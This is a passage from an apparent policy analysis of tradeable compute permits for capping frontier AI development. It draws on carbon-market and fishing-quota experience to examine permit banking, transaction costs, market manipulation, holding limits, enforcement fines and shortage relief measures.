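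The second crash took longer. The 2008 financial crisis cut industrial production, and companies could also meet part of their obligations with cheap credits from projects outside Europe. By 2013, the surplus was about 2 billion permits, roughly what companies needed for a year. The price never reached zero this time, because companies could save these permits for later years, when they expected a tighter cap.

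The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million permits. In 2015 it agreed to create the Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts the number of permits at auction by a formula. When the reserve started in January 2019, the EU would move 24% of the surplus from auctions to the reserve over a year if the surplus exceeded 833 million permits. It would release 100 million permits if the surplus fell below 400 million. The EU has since cancelled many of the permits in the reserve.

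The price nearly tripled during 2018, before the reserve had taken in any permits. Companies that expected scarcity in the 2020s bid up the price to get permits early. A believable promise to tighten a cap can therefore raise the price years in advance, provided that permits bought now will still be valid when the cap tightens.

A compute regulator could avoid the mistake of the first phase by collecting a year of audited figures before setting a cap, although year-old figures might already be well out of date. The second crash is more worrying, because about ten years passed between the recession that created the surplus and the first withdrawals into the reserve. With the same delay, an AI scheme would fail to constrain developers for longer than many of its supporters expect the dangerous period to last. An automatic rule that ran every quarter from the first day would be faster and would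 not need a new political agreement each time.

### Saving permits for later

Banking, or saving unused permits for a later period, reduces price swings by linking one year's price to the next. California allows it with very few restrictions, and Bornstein and Bedi would allow it for compute.

Suppose the three labs have a cap of 120 this year and 120 next year, and all expect a breakthrough next year that makes every unit worth 30 more. Without banking, the price is 40 this year and 70 next year. Banking lets a lab save a permit now and use it or sell it at the higher price next year. If money next year is worth 10% less to the labs than money today, they save permits until next year's price is only 10% above this year's.

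| | Price this year | Price next year | Use this year | Use next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without banking | 40 | 70 | 120 | 120 |
| With banking | 52 | 58 | 83 | 157 |

The labs save 37 permits. Prices are much steadier and total use over the two years is still 240 units, but they now use 157 of those units in the second year, 31% more than that year's cap.

Saving permits for later hardly matters in a carbon market. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a tonne emitted next year does about as much damage as a tonne emitted today, and early cuts are welcome. But saving could matter a great deal in a scheme meant to slow AI, because labs would be keeping their permits for when compute had become most productive, which is when supporters of pacing would most want to limit it. A few years of light use could leave developers with enough permits for a sudden burst of research.

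The labs could save 37 permits for the second year, but they could not save unused chip time. They would need enough chips for 157 units of computing that year, after using only 83 in the first. A shortage of chips might prevent this burst, though a regulator could hardly rely on that.

The regulator could limit how many permits each developer carries over, or reduce the amount of compute that a saved permit covers. If a permit saved for a year covered only half a unit, nobody in the example would save one, because half of next year's price of 70 is less than this year's 40. Either rule would make the price less stable. A regulator that wanted to save energy should probably allow unrestricted banking, and one that wanted to slow AI should probably restrict it.

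### Few traders and costly trades

The price of 40 is based on the assumption that the labs take the market price as given. If A and C were the only labs in the market, they would have to bargain. C loses 600 by giving up 20 units of compute, and A gains 1,000 by getting them, so they could agree on any total between those amounts, or 30 to 50 per permit. B's presence narrows the range. If A offers only 30, C can sell a few permits to B, which values its next unit at almost 40. If C demands 50, A can try to buy from B instead. Each additional trader gives the others another alternative, so with hundreds of traders the range would be small.

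Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so months could pass between permit trades, and some developers might buy permits to hold back a rival. A developer trying to value a permit might have to rely on a single old deal between two companies with unusual needs. Regular public auctions like California's carbon auctions would help, because they would produce a new price every few months even if developers never traded with one another.

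Trading also costs money. In Resources' *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control* (1995), the economist Robert Stavins lists the costs of finding a partner, of bargaining, and of monitoring and enforcing the trade. Usually, traders bear the first two and the government bears the third. *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets* points out that simulations of the gains from permit trading ignore these costs.

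Suppose brokers and lawyers charge the labs 10 for every permit that changes hands. A and C now stop trading when the gap between their values has shrunk to 10, which happens after 15 permits instead of 20. The gain from trade is 375 before fees, and the fees come to 150, so the labs gain 225 instead of 400. They lose 150 to the fees and another 25 because five worthwhile trades never happen. As Stavins points out, transaction costs raise the total cost of meeting a cap by more than the fees themselves.

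A flat charge can be worse. If every deal needed a government review that cost the labs 500, A and C would not trade, since they can gain only 400. Administrative requirements similarly eliminated almost all the potential gains from trading water-pollution permits on the Fox River in Wisconsin. A market in the right to add lead to petrol worked much better in the 1980s. It had few administrative requirements, and the oil refineries were already used to trading with one another.

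AI developers resemble the refineries in some ways, since they already negotiate very large compute contracts with cloud companies. But a government that saw compute as a national security matter might want to approve every sale, which is the kind of rule Stavins advises against. It would be safer to approve developers once, when they open an account, and then let them trade freely.

Permit markets also become more complicated as permits go from being based on an input, such as the lead in petrol, to emissions, then people's exposure to them, and finally risk. Stavins suggests that this is why governments had set up markets in inputs and emissions but none in exposure or risk. GPU-hours are an input. Christoph's risk-weighted permits are meant to track risk more closely, but they would make trading harder. If A needs 0.8 permits per unit and C needs 1.5, then 15 permits would cover 10 units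 at C but almost 19 at A. Both labs would have to guess at future safety ratings before they could agree on a price.

Transaction costs also affect whether the first allocation matters. With a constant fee of 10 per permit, a small change in the allocation does not change how much compute each lab ends up using. If A had started with 41 permits and C with 39, they would trade 14 instead of 15, and each would end up with as many as before. But if the fee per permit rose with the size of the deal, a lab that received more permits at the start would end up using more compute. Stavins thinks rising fees are unlikely because traders can split a large deal into small ones, though a high fixed charge for each deal would discourage splitting.

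### Permits and chip rentals

Chip rents and permit prices would affect each other. Suppose the labs' values include what they would pay for chips, and there are only enough chips for 150 units. Without a cap, the labs compete for chips until the rent reaches 30 a unit. A cap of 120 raises the combined cost of rent and permit to 40 a unit and leaves a fifth of the chips idle. Chip owners cut the rent to attract customers until it barely covers the cost of running a chip, say 5, so the permit costs the remaining 35. If the cap were 180, the supply of chips would be the limit, so the rent would stay at 30 and permits would be worth nothing.

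A tight cap therefore moves money from chip owners to whoever first receives the permits. A permit price of zero does not necessarily mean that something is wrong with the scheme. During a chip shortage, a cap might have no effect for a year or two and then start to bind when new factories open.

The compute futures that exchanges hope to launch would track only the rent. ICE (2026), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced in May that it would list futures based on an index that the company Ornn compiles from rental prices in actual transactions. CME Group (2026) announced in August that it would launch its H100 contract and another for the newer B200 chip on October 5. Both exchanges said their launches depended on regulatory approval.

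A developer that plans to rent 100 H100s for a month could buy 100 of CME's futures contracts, which together cover 73,000 GPU-hours. If it buys them at $2.50 an hour and the index then rises to $3, it pays $36,500 more in rent and receives $36,500 from the futures. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the contracts would run up to 36 months ahead.

These futures would give no protection against a rise in permit prices, and they could leave a lab worse off. In the example of labs with chips for 150 units, a lab might have used futures to lock in a rent of 30 before the government announced the cap of 120. When the rent fell to 5, the lab would lose 25 a unit on its futures. It would also pay the rent of 5 and the permit price of 35, for a total of 65 a unit. A lab that had bought no futures would pay 40. Developers in a quota scheme would need a separate market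 in permit futures, like the one for European carbon permits.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) set November 9 as the end of its extended review of CME's contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). CME's chief executive questioned the length of the review in August, when the prediction market Kalshi was offering a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026) reports that other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on November 18.

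The CFTC's main concerns are how the indexes are calculated and whether anyone could manipulate them, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). Companies negotiate many rental deals in private, so an index may miss much of the market, and a very large buyer or supplier might be able to influence it. Even if nobody manipulates an index, it may not match what a particular developer pays, since rents vary by chip, location and contract length.

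A permit market would have some of the same large traders, but its regulator would start with better information. The regulator would issue every permit and record every change of owner, and it could require the buyer and seller to report the price.

Rental prices could also help convert different chips into one unit. If a B200 rents for twice as much as an H100, the companies that use them presumably find an hour on the B200 about twice as useful. The regulator would have to use rents from before the cap, though. Once permits existed, any chip that the conversion table undervalued would need too few permits, and developers would pay more to rent it.

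## Could one developer buy up the permits?

In the three-lab market, lab A could buy all 120 permits, but it would have to pay 80 to get the last one from B. If it pays that price for each of the 80 permits it lacks, it spends 6,400. It can use only 100 units of compute, worth 5,000 in total, so it loses 1,400 and leaves 20 permits idle. Ordinary trading would have left it 3,400 ahead, so cornering the market makes sense only if shutting out B and C is worth at least 4,800 to A. That is nearly the value of all the compute A could use, but a developer that expects the winner of a race to take most of the market might still pay it.

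A developer can do harm without buying all the permits. It might trade in a way that moves the permit price in its own favour, or buy extra permits to hold its rivals back.

### Moving the price

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) analysed how a single powerful firm could manipulate a permit market. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes the model, in which one large firm knows that its trades affect the price and many small firms take the price as given.

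Suppose A is the large firm. If A uses x units, B and C share the other 120 − x, and the price settles at

p = 10 + x/2

Every extra unit A buys therefore adds 0.5 to the price of all the permits it buys. If A starts with 40 free permits, it does best by buying 15 more instead of 20. It gives up some useful compute, but the price drops from 40 to 37.5 and its profit rises from 3,400 to 3,425. If A starts with more permits than it needs, it gains by selling too few. With F free permits, its most profitable use is

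x = 45 + F/4

| A's free permits | A uses | Price | Value of all three labs' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 32.5 | 7,431 |
| 40 | 55 | 37.5 | 7,581 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 7,600 |
| 100 | 70 | 45 | 7,525 |
| 120 | 75 | 47.5 | 7,431 |

The harm disappears when A starts with 60 permits, the number it would use in a competitive market, because it then has no need to buy or sell. But a regulator that knew this number for every lab could assign the permits directly and would have little need for a market.

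When developers can save permits, a large seller is more dangerous than a large buyer. In a simulation that Montero describes, a firm that began with all the saved permits raised the opening price by 55% and total costs by 28% compared with competition. A firm of the same size that began with none lowered the opening price by only about 4% and raised total costs by 7%. Sellers held out because they knew the large buyer would have to come back for more. In AI, the main concern would be an incumbent with a generous free quota and the right to save it.

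Hahn's model doesn't fit a market with only a few large traders. When there are almost no small firms, it predicts that the large ones will hardly trade with each other, even when trading would benefit them. A later model, in which every firm is large, predicts less trade than would be efficient, but still a substantial amount. Montero finds neither approach entirely satisfactory, so there is no reliable formula for how far five or six AI developers could distort the price.

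### Holding rivals back

*Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) describes another reason for a large firm to hold permits. If its rivals have to pay more for permits, they produce less, and the large firm can sell its own products for more.

Suppose A gains an extra 15 for each unit it holds because its rivals go without. It bids as if each unit were worth 15 more, and the price rises from 40 to 45. A uses 70 units, B uses 35 and C uses 15. Excluding the extra 15 per unit, which A gains at its rivals' expense, the total value of the labs' compute falls from 7,600 to 7,525, because A's compute is worth 350 more than before and the compute B and C use is worth 425 less in total.

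This calculation assumes that A ignores its own effect on the price. A now pays 1,350 for 30 permits instead of 800 for 20, and even with the extra 15 per unit, it would have been slightly better off staying at 60 units. If A took its effect on the price into account, its wish to keep permits cheap would partly offset its wish to exclude rivals, and it would stop at 62.5 units. The labs' compute would then be worth 7,595, almost as much as in a competitive market.

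If A instead starts with 100 permits, both motives lead it to hold on to permits. It keeps 77.5, and the total value falls to 7,370. This agrees with Misiolek and Elder, who found that exclusion can make Hahn's problem better or worse, depending on who initially receives the permits.

Exclusion seems more likely with compute permits than with pollution permits. A steelmaker that can't afford more carbon permits can install cleaner equipment and keep making steel. An AI developer without permits can look for better algorithms, but it can't run the training job it had planned. Under a scheme like Plan A, it couldn't build the chips either. A competitor also gains more from shutting it out, because the leading developers sell similar products to the same customers, and few customers may buy a model that arrives six months late.

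Montero doubts that exclusion changes permit trading much. In one of his examples, a dominant firm has power over both permits and the product it sells, yet it trades exactly as many permits as a competitive firm would. The firm wants to keep permits from its rivals, but it also cuts its own output to raise the product's price, so it needs fewer permits. This second effect would be weaker in AI if the leading developer wanted to use as much compute as possible to stay ahead.

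The evidence from pollution markets is mostly reassuring. Four firms received 43% of the permits in the first phase of the US sulphur market (1995 to 1999), but the two studies Montero reviews found no sign of manipulation. The four firms later bought heavily, but two of them had also sold more than a million permits each by the end of 2000, which a buyer trying to hold prices down would not do. Neither study directly compared prices with firms' costs.

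The evidence from the smog market around Los Angeles is less clear. Electricity generators received nearly a quarter of the permits. Economists found that during the power crisis of 2000 and 2001, the generators used high permit prices to justify higher bids for their electricity. They didn't need a large share of the permits to do this, because the market was thin and prices varied widely from deal to deal. AI developers could similarly point to an expensive permit deal when they raised prices.

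Laboratory experiments are more worrying. In permit markets with one dominant firm and several small ones, the dominant firm repeatedly wasted permits to drive rivals out of the product market.

### What happened to fishing quotas

In many fisheries, the government caps the total catch and gives out shares of it, which holders can sell or lease. These markets have run for decades, long enough to show who ends up with the shares.

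Iceland extended tradeable fishing quotas to all species in 1991, when the ten largest companies held 24% of the total. Their share had reached 52% by 2020, according to the research institute Matís, and the updated edition of its *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry* puts the current share at 57.7%. No company may hold more than 12%. The Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023) puts the largest, Brim, at 11.34% in January 2023.

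The Icelandic limit has a large gap. If a company owns less than half of another, the other's quota doesn't count towards its 12% limit, and many of the larger companies have bought stakes in one another. A draft bill in 2025 would have counted two companies' quotas together once one owned 20% of the other, but it drew heavy criticism and went no further.

The American fishery for surfclams and ocean quahogs (two kinds of clam) began trading quota in 1990 with no limit on how much one owner could hold. Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues report in *Fair Shares* (2026) that crew jobs fell from about 600 to about 250 within seven years. Ownership of the quota was only mildly concentrated, but a few large companies leased shares from other owners and did most of the fishing.

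A rule published in the Federal Register (2022) introduced limits 32 years later. One holder may own up to 35% of the surfclam quota and 40% of the quahog quota. Including leased quota, it may control up to 65% of a year's surfclam catch and 70% of the quahog catch. Nobody was over these limits when they took effect, so they did not reduce existing concentration.

Other fisheries have chosen very different limits:

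| Fishery | Limit for one holder | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska halibut | 0.5% to 1.5%, depending on the area | Most owners must be on board and may not lease their quota |
| Pacific groundfish | 2.7% | A company challenged the limit and lost in 2020 |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | About 6% | The largest producers landed more than this by leasing |
| New England groundfish | 15.5% of all species combined | Blue Harvest, owned by a private investment firm, reached 12%, then went bankrupt |

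The Alaskan figures come from NOAA Fisheries' *Quota Share Use Caps And Vessel IFQ Caps* (2024), and the others from Spiegel and colleagues.

In fisheries, tradeable permits tend to accumulate in a few hands, and companies find ways around ownership limits. There is much weaker evidence that anyone buys permits to hurt rivals. Large boats and modern processing plants are cheaper per fish, so consolidation would probably have happened without that motive. Economists advising the US government also found no sign that companies withheld surfclam quota to influence prices. AI has strong economies of scale too, and it starts out far more concentrated than any of these fisheries.

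### Limits on holdings

If no lab may hold more than half the permits, A has to stop at 60, and the price returns to 40. This limit works perfectly because 60 happens to be the efficient number. With a 40% limit, A could hold only 48 permits, and the labs' compute would be worth 7,492, which is less than the 7,525 it would be worth if there were no limit and A excluded its rivals.

A holding limit also blocks a developer that has a good reason to buy. After the breakthrough that makes every unit worth 60 more to A alone, A would use 100 units. Limiting A to 60 units cuts the value of the labs' compute by 1,200, from 12,400 to 11,200, though someone who mainly wants to slow the leading developer might welcome that loss. A would bid more whether it had made a breakthrough or was trying to exclude its rivals, and the regulator might not be able to tell which.

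The limits used in fishing are too low for frontier AI. Under a 12% limit, it would take at least nine developers to use all the permits. With five developers, any limit below 20% leaves some permits unused.

How the regulator counts ownership matters as much as the percentage it sets as the limit. Google develops its own models and also owns part of Anthropic. Under Iceland's rule, Anthropic's permits wouldn't count towards Google's limit unless Google owned at least half the company. The clam fishery counts partial ownership as full ownership, so under its rule all of Anthropic's permits would count. If that rule applied to listed companies, a pension fund with a few shares in every developer would be treated as controlling the whole market. A threshold like the 20% in Iceland's draft bill would avoid this, but investors would then know how large a stake they could buy before a developer's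 permits counted towards their limit.

A compute regulator would need to set the limit on each developer's permits before trading begins. US law treats fishing quotas as permits that the government can revoke without compensation, but Spiegel and colleagues found that holders borrow against them, regard them as property and resist reform. The regulator would also need to limit leased permits and decide whether anyone could grant exceptions. New Zealand's fisheries minister can let a company exceed its limit after consulting other quota holders, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Quota Management System*. The same power over compute permits would attract intense lobbying.

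### Other remedies

A use-it-or-lose-it rule takes back permits that a developer leaves idle. It would have recovered the 20 spare permits in the attempt to corner the market, but it would not help in the milder case, where A uses all 70 of its units. Developers could also evade it easily by running pointless jobs. Alaska's fishery managers revoked inactive owners' shares in 2012, but those shares covered only about 2,000 pounds of fish. In a scheme to slow AI, the rule would be counterproductive, because idle permits reduce the amount of compute used and the regulator would be putting those permits back into use.

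If permits were short-lived and auctioned frequently, a developer would have to pay again each year to exclude its rivals. But it would also be harder to plan a data centre that takes years to pay for itself. A large bidder can also manipulate the auctions. Suppose the government auctions all 120 permits at a single price. If A bids honestly, it buys 60 at 40 each and gains 1,800. If it bids nothing, B and C get all the permits, and A can then buy 45 from them at 32.5 each and gain 2,025. But A might not risk this, because its rivals could refuse to sell.

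Montero proposes a refund that removes the incentive to underbid. After the refund, each lab has paid what its permits would have been worth to the other labs. For A's 60 permits that is 1,500, so A gets back 900 of the 2,400 it paid. B gets back 400 and C gets back 100. The government keeps 3,400 of the 4,800 it would otherwise have raised and has to explain why the largest developer received the largest refund. Exclusion would still be possible, because A's honest bid would include the extra 15 per unit and win it 70 permits.

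The regulator could also extend the newcomers' reserve, with its ban on sales, to small developers. If C has 20 reserved permits in the exclusion example, it keeps its 20 units of compute, but A and B compete for the rest and the price rises to 47.5. B drops to 32.5 units, so more of the reduction falls on B. Alaska reserves between 20% and 100% of the halibut and sablefish quota in some areas for coastal communities. Maine and New Hampshire run "permit banks" that lease quota to small fishing businesses, typically below the market price, though they often hold too little to make much difference.

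Disclosure helps with all of these remedies. New Zealand keeps public registers of who owns quota and who holds the right to each year's catch. In *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery*, Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle could group companies with directors in common before measuring concentration. Finding the owners takes much more work where records are poor. Iceland's Competition Authority, for example, opened an investigation into the ownership links between fishing companies.

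Public registers would have greater drawbacks in AI. They could reveal planned training runs, as large orders can, and rivals could use the figures to coordinate their bids. To limit these risks, the regulator could collect ownership and trading records immediately but wait several months to publish them.

### Would fewer developers be easier to oversee?

Some concentration of permits might make a compute cap safer. Auditors can inspect five companies more thoroughly than fifty, fewer companies hold model files that someone could steal, and a developer with a secure lead has less reason to rush. On this view, a regulator might welcome one developer buying up the others' permits.

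Bornstein and Bedi also see danger in this concentration. They ask what would happen if the goals of a few companies diverged from the public's, and whether any government could stop a company that had developed AI as capable as people across most tasks. Their allocation formula would let the regulator give fewer permits to a company that acted monopolistically. That would weaken a large developer that depended on free permits, but not one rich enough to buy the permits it needed.

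The argument that fewer developers are easier to oversee is strongest when there are many of them. Going from fifty developers to five would save far more auditing than going from five to one. With only one left, the regulator would have no competitors whose figures it could compare and whose staff might report cheating. It would also find it harder to suspend a company that was the only supplier of an essential service. The permits would go to the developer willing to pay the most to be alone, which might not have the best safeguards. A regulator that wanted only a few developers at the frontier could license them based on their safety records, but it would still need a limit on permit holdings to keep one from buying out the rest.

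## What happens when a developer uses more compute than its permits cover?

A developer that can't get enough permits might run its chips anyway. In pollution markets, regulators fine the offender and take permits from its later allocations. These sanctions have worked very well for power plants. But an AI developer may gain more from a single violation, and taking away later permits would undo less of the harm.

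### Settling the accounts

After each period, the regulator compares every developer's compute use with its permits, a process called settlement. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and settles it once a year. Power plants had until January 30, 2026 to finish reporting their 2025 emissions, according to EPA's *Key Program Dates & Contacts*, and then had about a month to buy any permits they lacked. The regulations, as published by J. J. Keller, also require a representative of each plant to question the people who run it and certify whether it followed the rules.

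Suppose compute permits worked the same way. Lab B, from the three-lab market, has 40 permits but uses 45 units of compute. It reports 45, and an auditor checks the figure against billing records and job logs. B then has a month to buy five more permits at the market price of 40. If it buys them, the regulator cancels all 45 permits and takes no further action. Otherwise, B has a shortfall of five.

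B can buy the five permits it lacks only if A or C has permits to spare. If A and C have used 75 of their 80 permits, B can buy the other five, and total use is 120 units, which is within the cap. But if A and C have used all 80, the three labs have used 125 units under a cap of 120. B might outbid A for five permits, but then A would be short. The chips have already run, so nobody can fix the shortage by using less. A fine is a sensible response to one careless or dishonest developer, but a market-wide shortage may need a different response, because some developers will fall short however high the fine is.

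### When does cheating pay?

Let p be the permit price, f the fine for each missing permit, and q the chance that an auditor finds the shortfall. A developer that leaves a unit uncovered saves p and expects to pay q × f. If it cares only about money, it complies when

q × f ≥ p

With a price of 40 and a 10% chance of detection, the fine must be at least 400.

A make-good rule adds to the cost of getting caught, because the developer has to repay the missing permit as well as the fine. If permits cost the same next year, and ignoring interest, the condition becomes

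q × (f + p) ≥ p

| Chance of detection | Fine needed without a make-good rule | Fine needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 360 |
| 25% | 160 | 120 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 90% | About 44 | About 4 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |

A make-good rule deters violations well if auditors catch nearly all of them, but poorly if they miss most. Even if auditors caught every violation, the regulator should charge something beyond the missing permits, since a developer could otherwise borrow permits interest-free.

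A fixed fine can become too small when the permit price rises. If a breakthrough raises the price from 40 to 70, the chance of detection needed for a fine of 400 to deter cheating rises from 10% to 17.5%. *Effective enforcement of a transferable emissions permit system with a self-reporting requirement* (Stranlund and Chavez, 2000) recommends tying the fine to the permit price, so that the regulator doesn't need more audits when the price rises. If the fine were ten times the permit price, a 10% chance of detection would deter cheating at any price.

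### Who cheats, and where should auditors look?

In *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, Stranlund and Dhanda (1999) model a competitive permit market and find that firms facing the same audits and fines all exceed their permits by the same amount, however much they pollute. If the result carries over to compute, the developer that needs the most compute would not cheat more than others facing the same audits and fines.

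Suppose a lab is fined 200 for its first missing permit, 210 for its second, 220 for its third, and so on, and every lab has a 10% chance of being audited. The expected fine is then 20 for the first missing permit, 21 for the second, and 22 for the third. Each lab leaves permits unbought until the expected fine for the next missing one equals the price of a permit.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
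| Use if everyone complies, at a price of 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Use with cheating, at a price of 30 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| Permits held | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Shortfall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Lab A uses more than twice as much compute as lab C, but each lab exceeds its permits by 10. A lab that badly wants more compute can always buy a permit for it, so cheating saves it only the price of the permit, which is the same for every lab.

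*Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant* (Malik, 1990) finds that cheating usually lowers the permit price, as in the example, because cheats buy fewer permits. A regulator that sees cheap permits could therefore conclude that developers are meeting the cap easily when they are ignoring it. Malik also describes cases in which the price could rise. For instance, if auditors tended to leave large permit holders alone, a cheat might buy extra permits to avoid suspicion.

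Cheating can also keep permits from going to the firms that value them most. Malik found that trade still allocates them correctly if audits are random or depend only on the size of the shortfall. An AI regulator would probably fail to meet this condition, because it would choose whom to audit partly by how much electricity a data centre draws. In a market with few firms, one firm's cheating can shift the permit price enough to change how much compute all the others use.

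Since every firm has the same reason to cheat, Stranlund and Dhanda conclude that a regulator with a limited budget should audit them all equally, provided that audit costs and fines are the same for every firm. In the example, doubling B's chance of an audit to 20% makes B comply, but B's permit purchases raise the price to 32, and A and C respond by cheating more. The total shortfall falls from 30 to 24. Spreading the same extra effort evenly, which gives each lab a 13.3% chance of an audit, reduces it to about 17. A 20% chance for every lab would end the cheating.

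The case for equal audits weakens when trading is expensive. If a buyer pays a fee of 10 on top of the permit price of 40, it saves 50 by cheating, while a seller gains only 40. With a fine of 400, deterring buyers takes a 12.5% chance of detection, and deterring sellers takes 10%. Market power matters too, because a dominant firm that moves the permit price is likely to affect whether every other firm complies, according to research that Chavez and Stranlund (2003) discuss. With five or six AI developers, the regulator could probably audit all of them closely. Its main difficulty would be that even a close audit might miss an overrun of several percent, which the fine then couldn't deter.

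### Two markets where nearly everyone complied

In the US sulphur market, a plant that emits more than its permits cover owes a fine of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation. It must pay without waiting for a demand, according to EPA (2019). PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) puts the adjusted fine at about $5,200 a ton for 2026. The agency also deducts permits to offset the excess, under the rules in EPA's *Excess Emissions* (2015). The owner can still face other legal action after paying the fine and losing the permits.

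US power plants have complied almost perfectly with sulfur dioxide permits. Stranlund and Dhanda cite official reports that no plant fell short in the first three years, from 1995 to 1997. In 2008, all 3,572 generating units held enough permits, according to EPOnline's *SO2 Emissions from Power Plants Continue to Decrease* (2009). But these permits were easy to enforce. Most plants have continuously running meters in their smokestacks, which make detection close to certain, while compute has no equally reliable meter yet. Permits were also cheap compared with the penalty, costing around a tenth of the fine or less in the late 1990s.

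The EU's carbon market fines companies €100, adjusted for inflation since 2013, for each tonne of emissions their permits don't cover. They must also surrender the missing permits the following year, and national governments publish the names of companies that fall short. Companies typically cover about 99% of emissions on time. The requirement to surrender missing permits became important when the permit price passed €100 in February 2023, because the fine alone would have cost a company little more than buying a permit. Paying the fine and still having to buy the permit cost more than €200 a tonne.

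### The Los Angeles shortage of 2000

The smog market around Los Angeles, known as RECLAIM, is a well-documented case of many companies running short of permits at once. It began in 1994, and in its first two years permits exceeded actual emissions by 40% to 60%, according to EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002). Permits were so cheap that by 1998 companies were installing pollution controls at only about a fifth of the expected rate. The regulator issued fewer permits every year, and by about 2000 the surplus was gone.

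That summer, a drought reduced hydropower in the Northwest, and power companies ran old, dirty plants around Los Angeles to meet demand. By then these companies had only about 14% of the year's permits, but they bought 67% of the permits sold that would expire in December, as the regional regulator found in South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001). The price of a permit to emit one ton of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, rose more than tenfold in a year:

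| When companies traded | Permits for | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2000 | $4,284 on average |
| 2000 | 2000 | About $45,600 on average |
| February 2001 | Not specified | $124,000 at the peak |
| Early 2003 | 2002 | Under $2,000 on average |

The last two prices come from South Coast AQMD's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003). Despite the high prices, total emissions in 2000 exceeded the cap by more than 5%, and 43 of roughly 350 facilities did not have enough credits to cover their emissions, according to South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2000 Compliance Year* (2002).

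EPA found evidence that some companies openly exceeded their limits because they made more from selling their extra output than they would pay in penalties. RECLAIM's designers had foreseen this and tied one penalty to the permit price, much as Stranlund and Chavez recommend. The regulator never used that penalty because it believed ordinary state fines were enough.

For example, the power company AES had exceeded the emissions limit at its Alamitos plant by 340 tons by the end of September 2000 (de Rouffignac, 2000, *AES shuts down 2,000 Mw in California until June 2001*). AES later paid $17 million, or at most $50,000 a ton, barely more than the average permit price that year. At one stage, its permit set a penalty of $10,000 for each day the plant ran without new pollution controls. A plant of that size can generate about 50,000 megawatt-hours a day, so the penalty was about 20 cents per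 megawatt-hour, a trivial part of the price of electricity.

In November the regulator went further and ordered the plant shut down, but California was running short of electricity. A month later, a settlement required AES to install pollution controls but let the plant reopen and run without penalty during power emergencies, as Oil & Gas Journal's *AES fined $17 million for pollution from power plant* (2000) reports. An AI regulator could also find it hard to keep a developer shut down if hospitals and banks rely on its models.

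RECLAIM, Southern California's emissions market, required companies to make up for any emissions above their permits, but the regulator had fallen several years behind on its audits. Companies kept spare permits off the market in case an audit found an old violation, which made the permit shortage worse.

In May 2001, the regulator took power plants out of the market and ordered them to install pollution controls. The plants could cover excess emissions by paying $15,000 a ton into a fund that financed cuts elsewhere. Prices then fell quickly. Some of the people EPA interviewed doubted that removing the power plants was the main reason, and companies were also installing a lot of new equipment. Emissions in 2001 exceeded the cap by only 28 tons, according to South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2001 Compliance Year* (2003).

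A compute scheme could easily repeat the early part of this story. A regulator that wanted developers' support might start with a generous cap, and developers might then plan their data centres and products around cheap permits. A breakthrough that made compute much more valuable could then have the same effect as the drought. But not every price spike requires intervention. EPA also studied sharp price rises in the sulphur market in 2005–06 and in another nitrogen oxide market in 2003, and both markets corrected themselves.

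### Which relief measures break the cap?

Regulators can prepare for a shortage by setting a price ceiling, letting companies borrow permits from a later year, or keeping an emergency reserve. Suppose a surge in demand makes every unit of compute worth 30 more to each of the three labs this year, and demand returns to normal next year. The cap is 120 in both years.

| Relief measure | Price this year | Use this year | Use over both years |
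|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 120 | 240 |
| Ceiling of 60, with unlimited extra permits | 60 | 150 | 270 |
| Reserve of 15 permits on top of the cap | 65 | 135 | 255 |
| Borrowing of up to 15 permits | 65 | 135 | 240 |
| Reserve of 15 permits within the cap | 70 | 120 | 225 |

A price ceiling lets total use exceed the cap, because the regulator has to sell as many permits as developers want at that price. A reserve on top of the cap also lets use exceed it, but only by a fixed amount. Borrowing lets use exceed this year's cap but keeps the two-year total unchanged if developers repay. A reserve inside the cap, like California's, keeps total use within the cap of 120. The regulator normally issues 105 permits and releases the other 15 in an emergency, which in this example lowers the price from 75 to 70. The drawback is that permits are scarcer in ordinary years, when the reserve is held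 back.

A fine can unintentionally set a price ceiling for permits. If detection is certain, the fine is 60 per missing permit, and there is no make-good rule requiring labs to cover the shortfall later, no lab will pay more than 60 for a permit. With a make-good rule, the fine becomes a charge for borrowing permits. Waiving fines for small overages also weakens the cap. One option in the South Coast AQMD's 2001 report was to waive fines for companies less than 5% over their limits, which would have let every company plan to pollute nearly 5% more than its limit.

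As with banking, the right choice depends on the scheme's aim. A price ceiling is reasonable for saving energy, but in a scheme to slow AI it would release extra compute just when a breakthrough had made compute most powerful. Borrowing could do the same, and using less compute the next year wouldn't restore the lost time. Developers that had borrowed heavily would also lobby for a looser cap. For slowing AI, the safest of these options is a reserve within the cap, perhaps open only to developers that need permits to keep serving customers.

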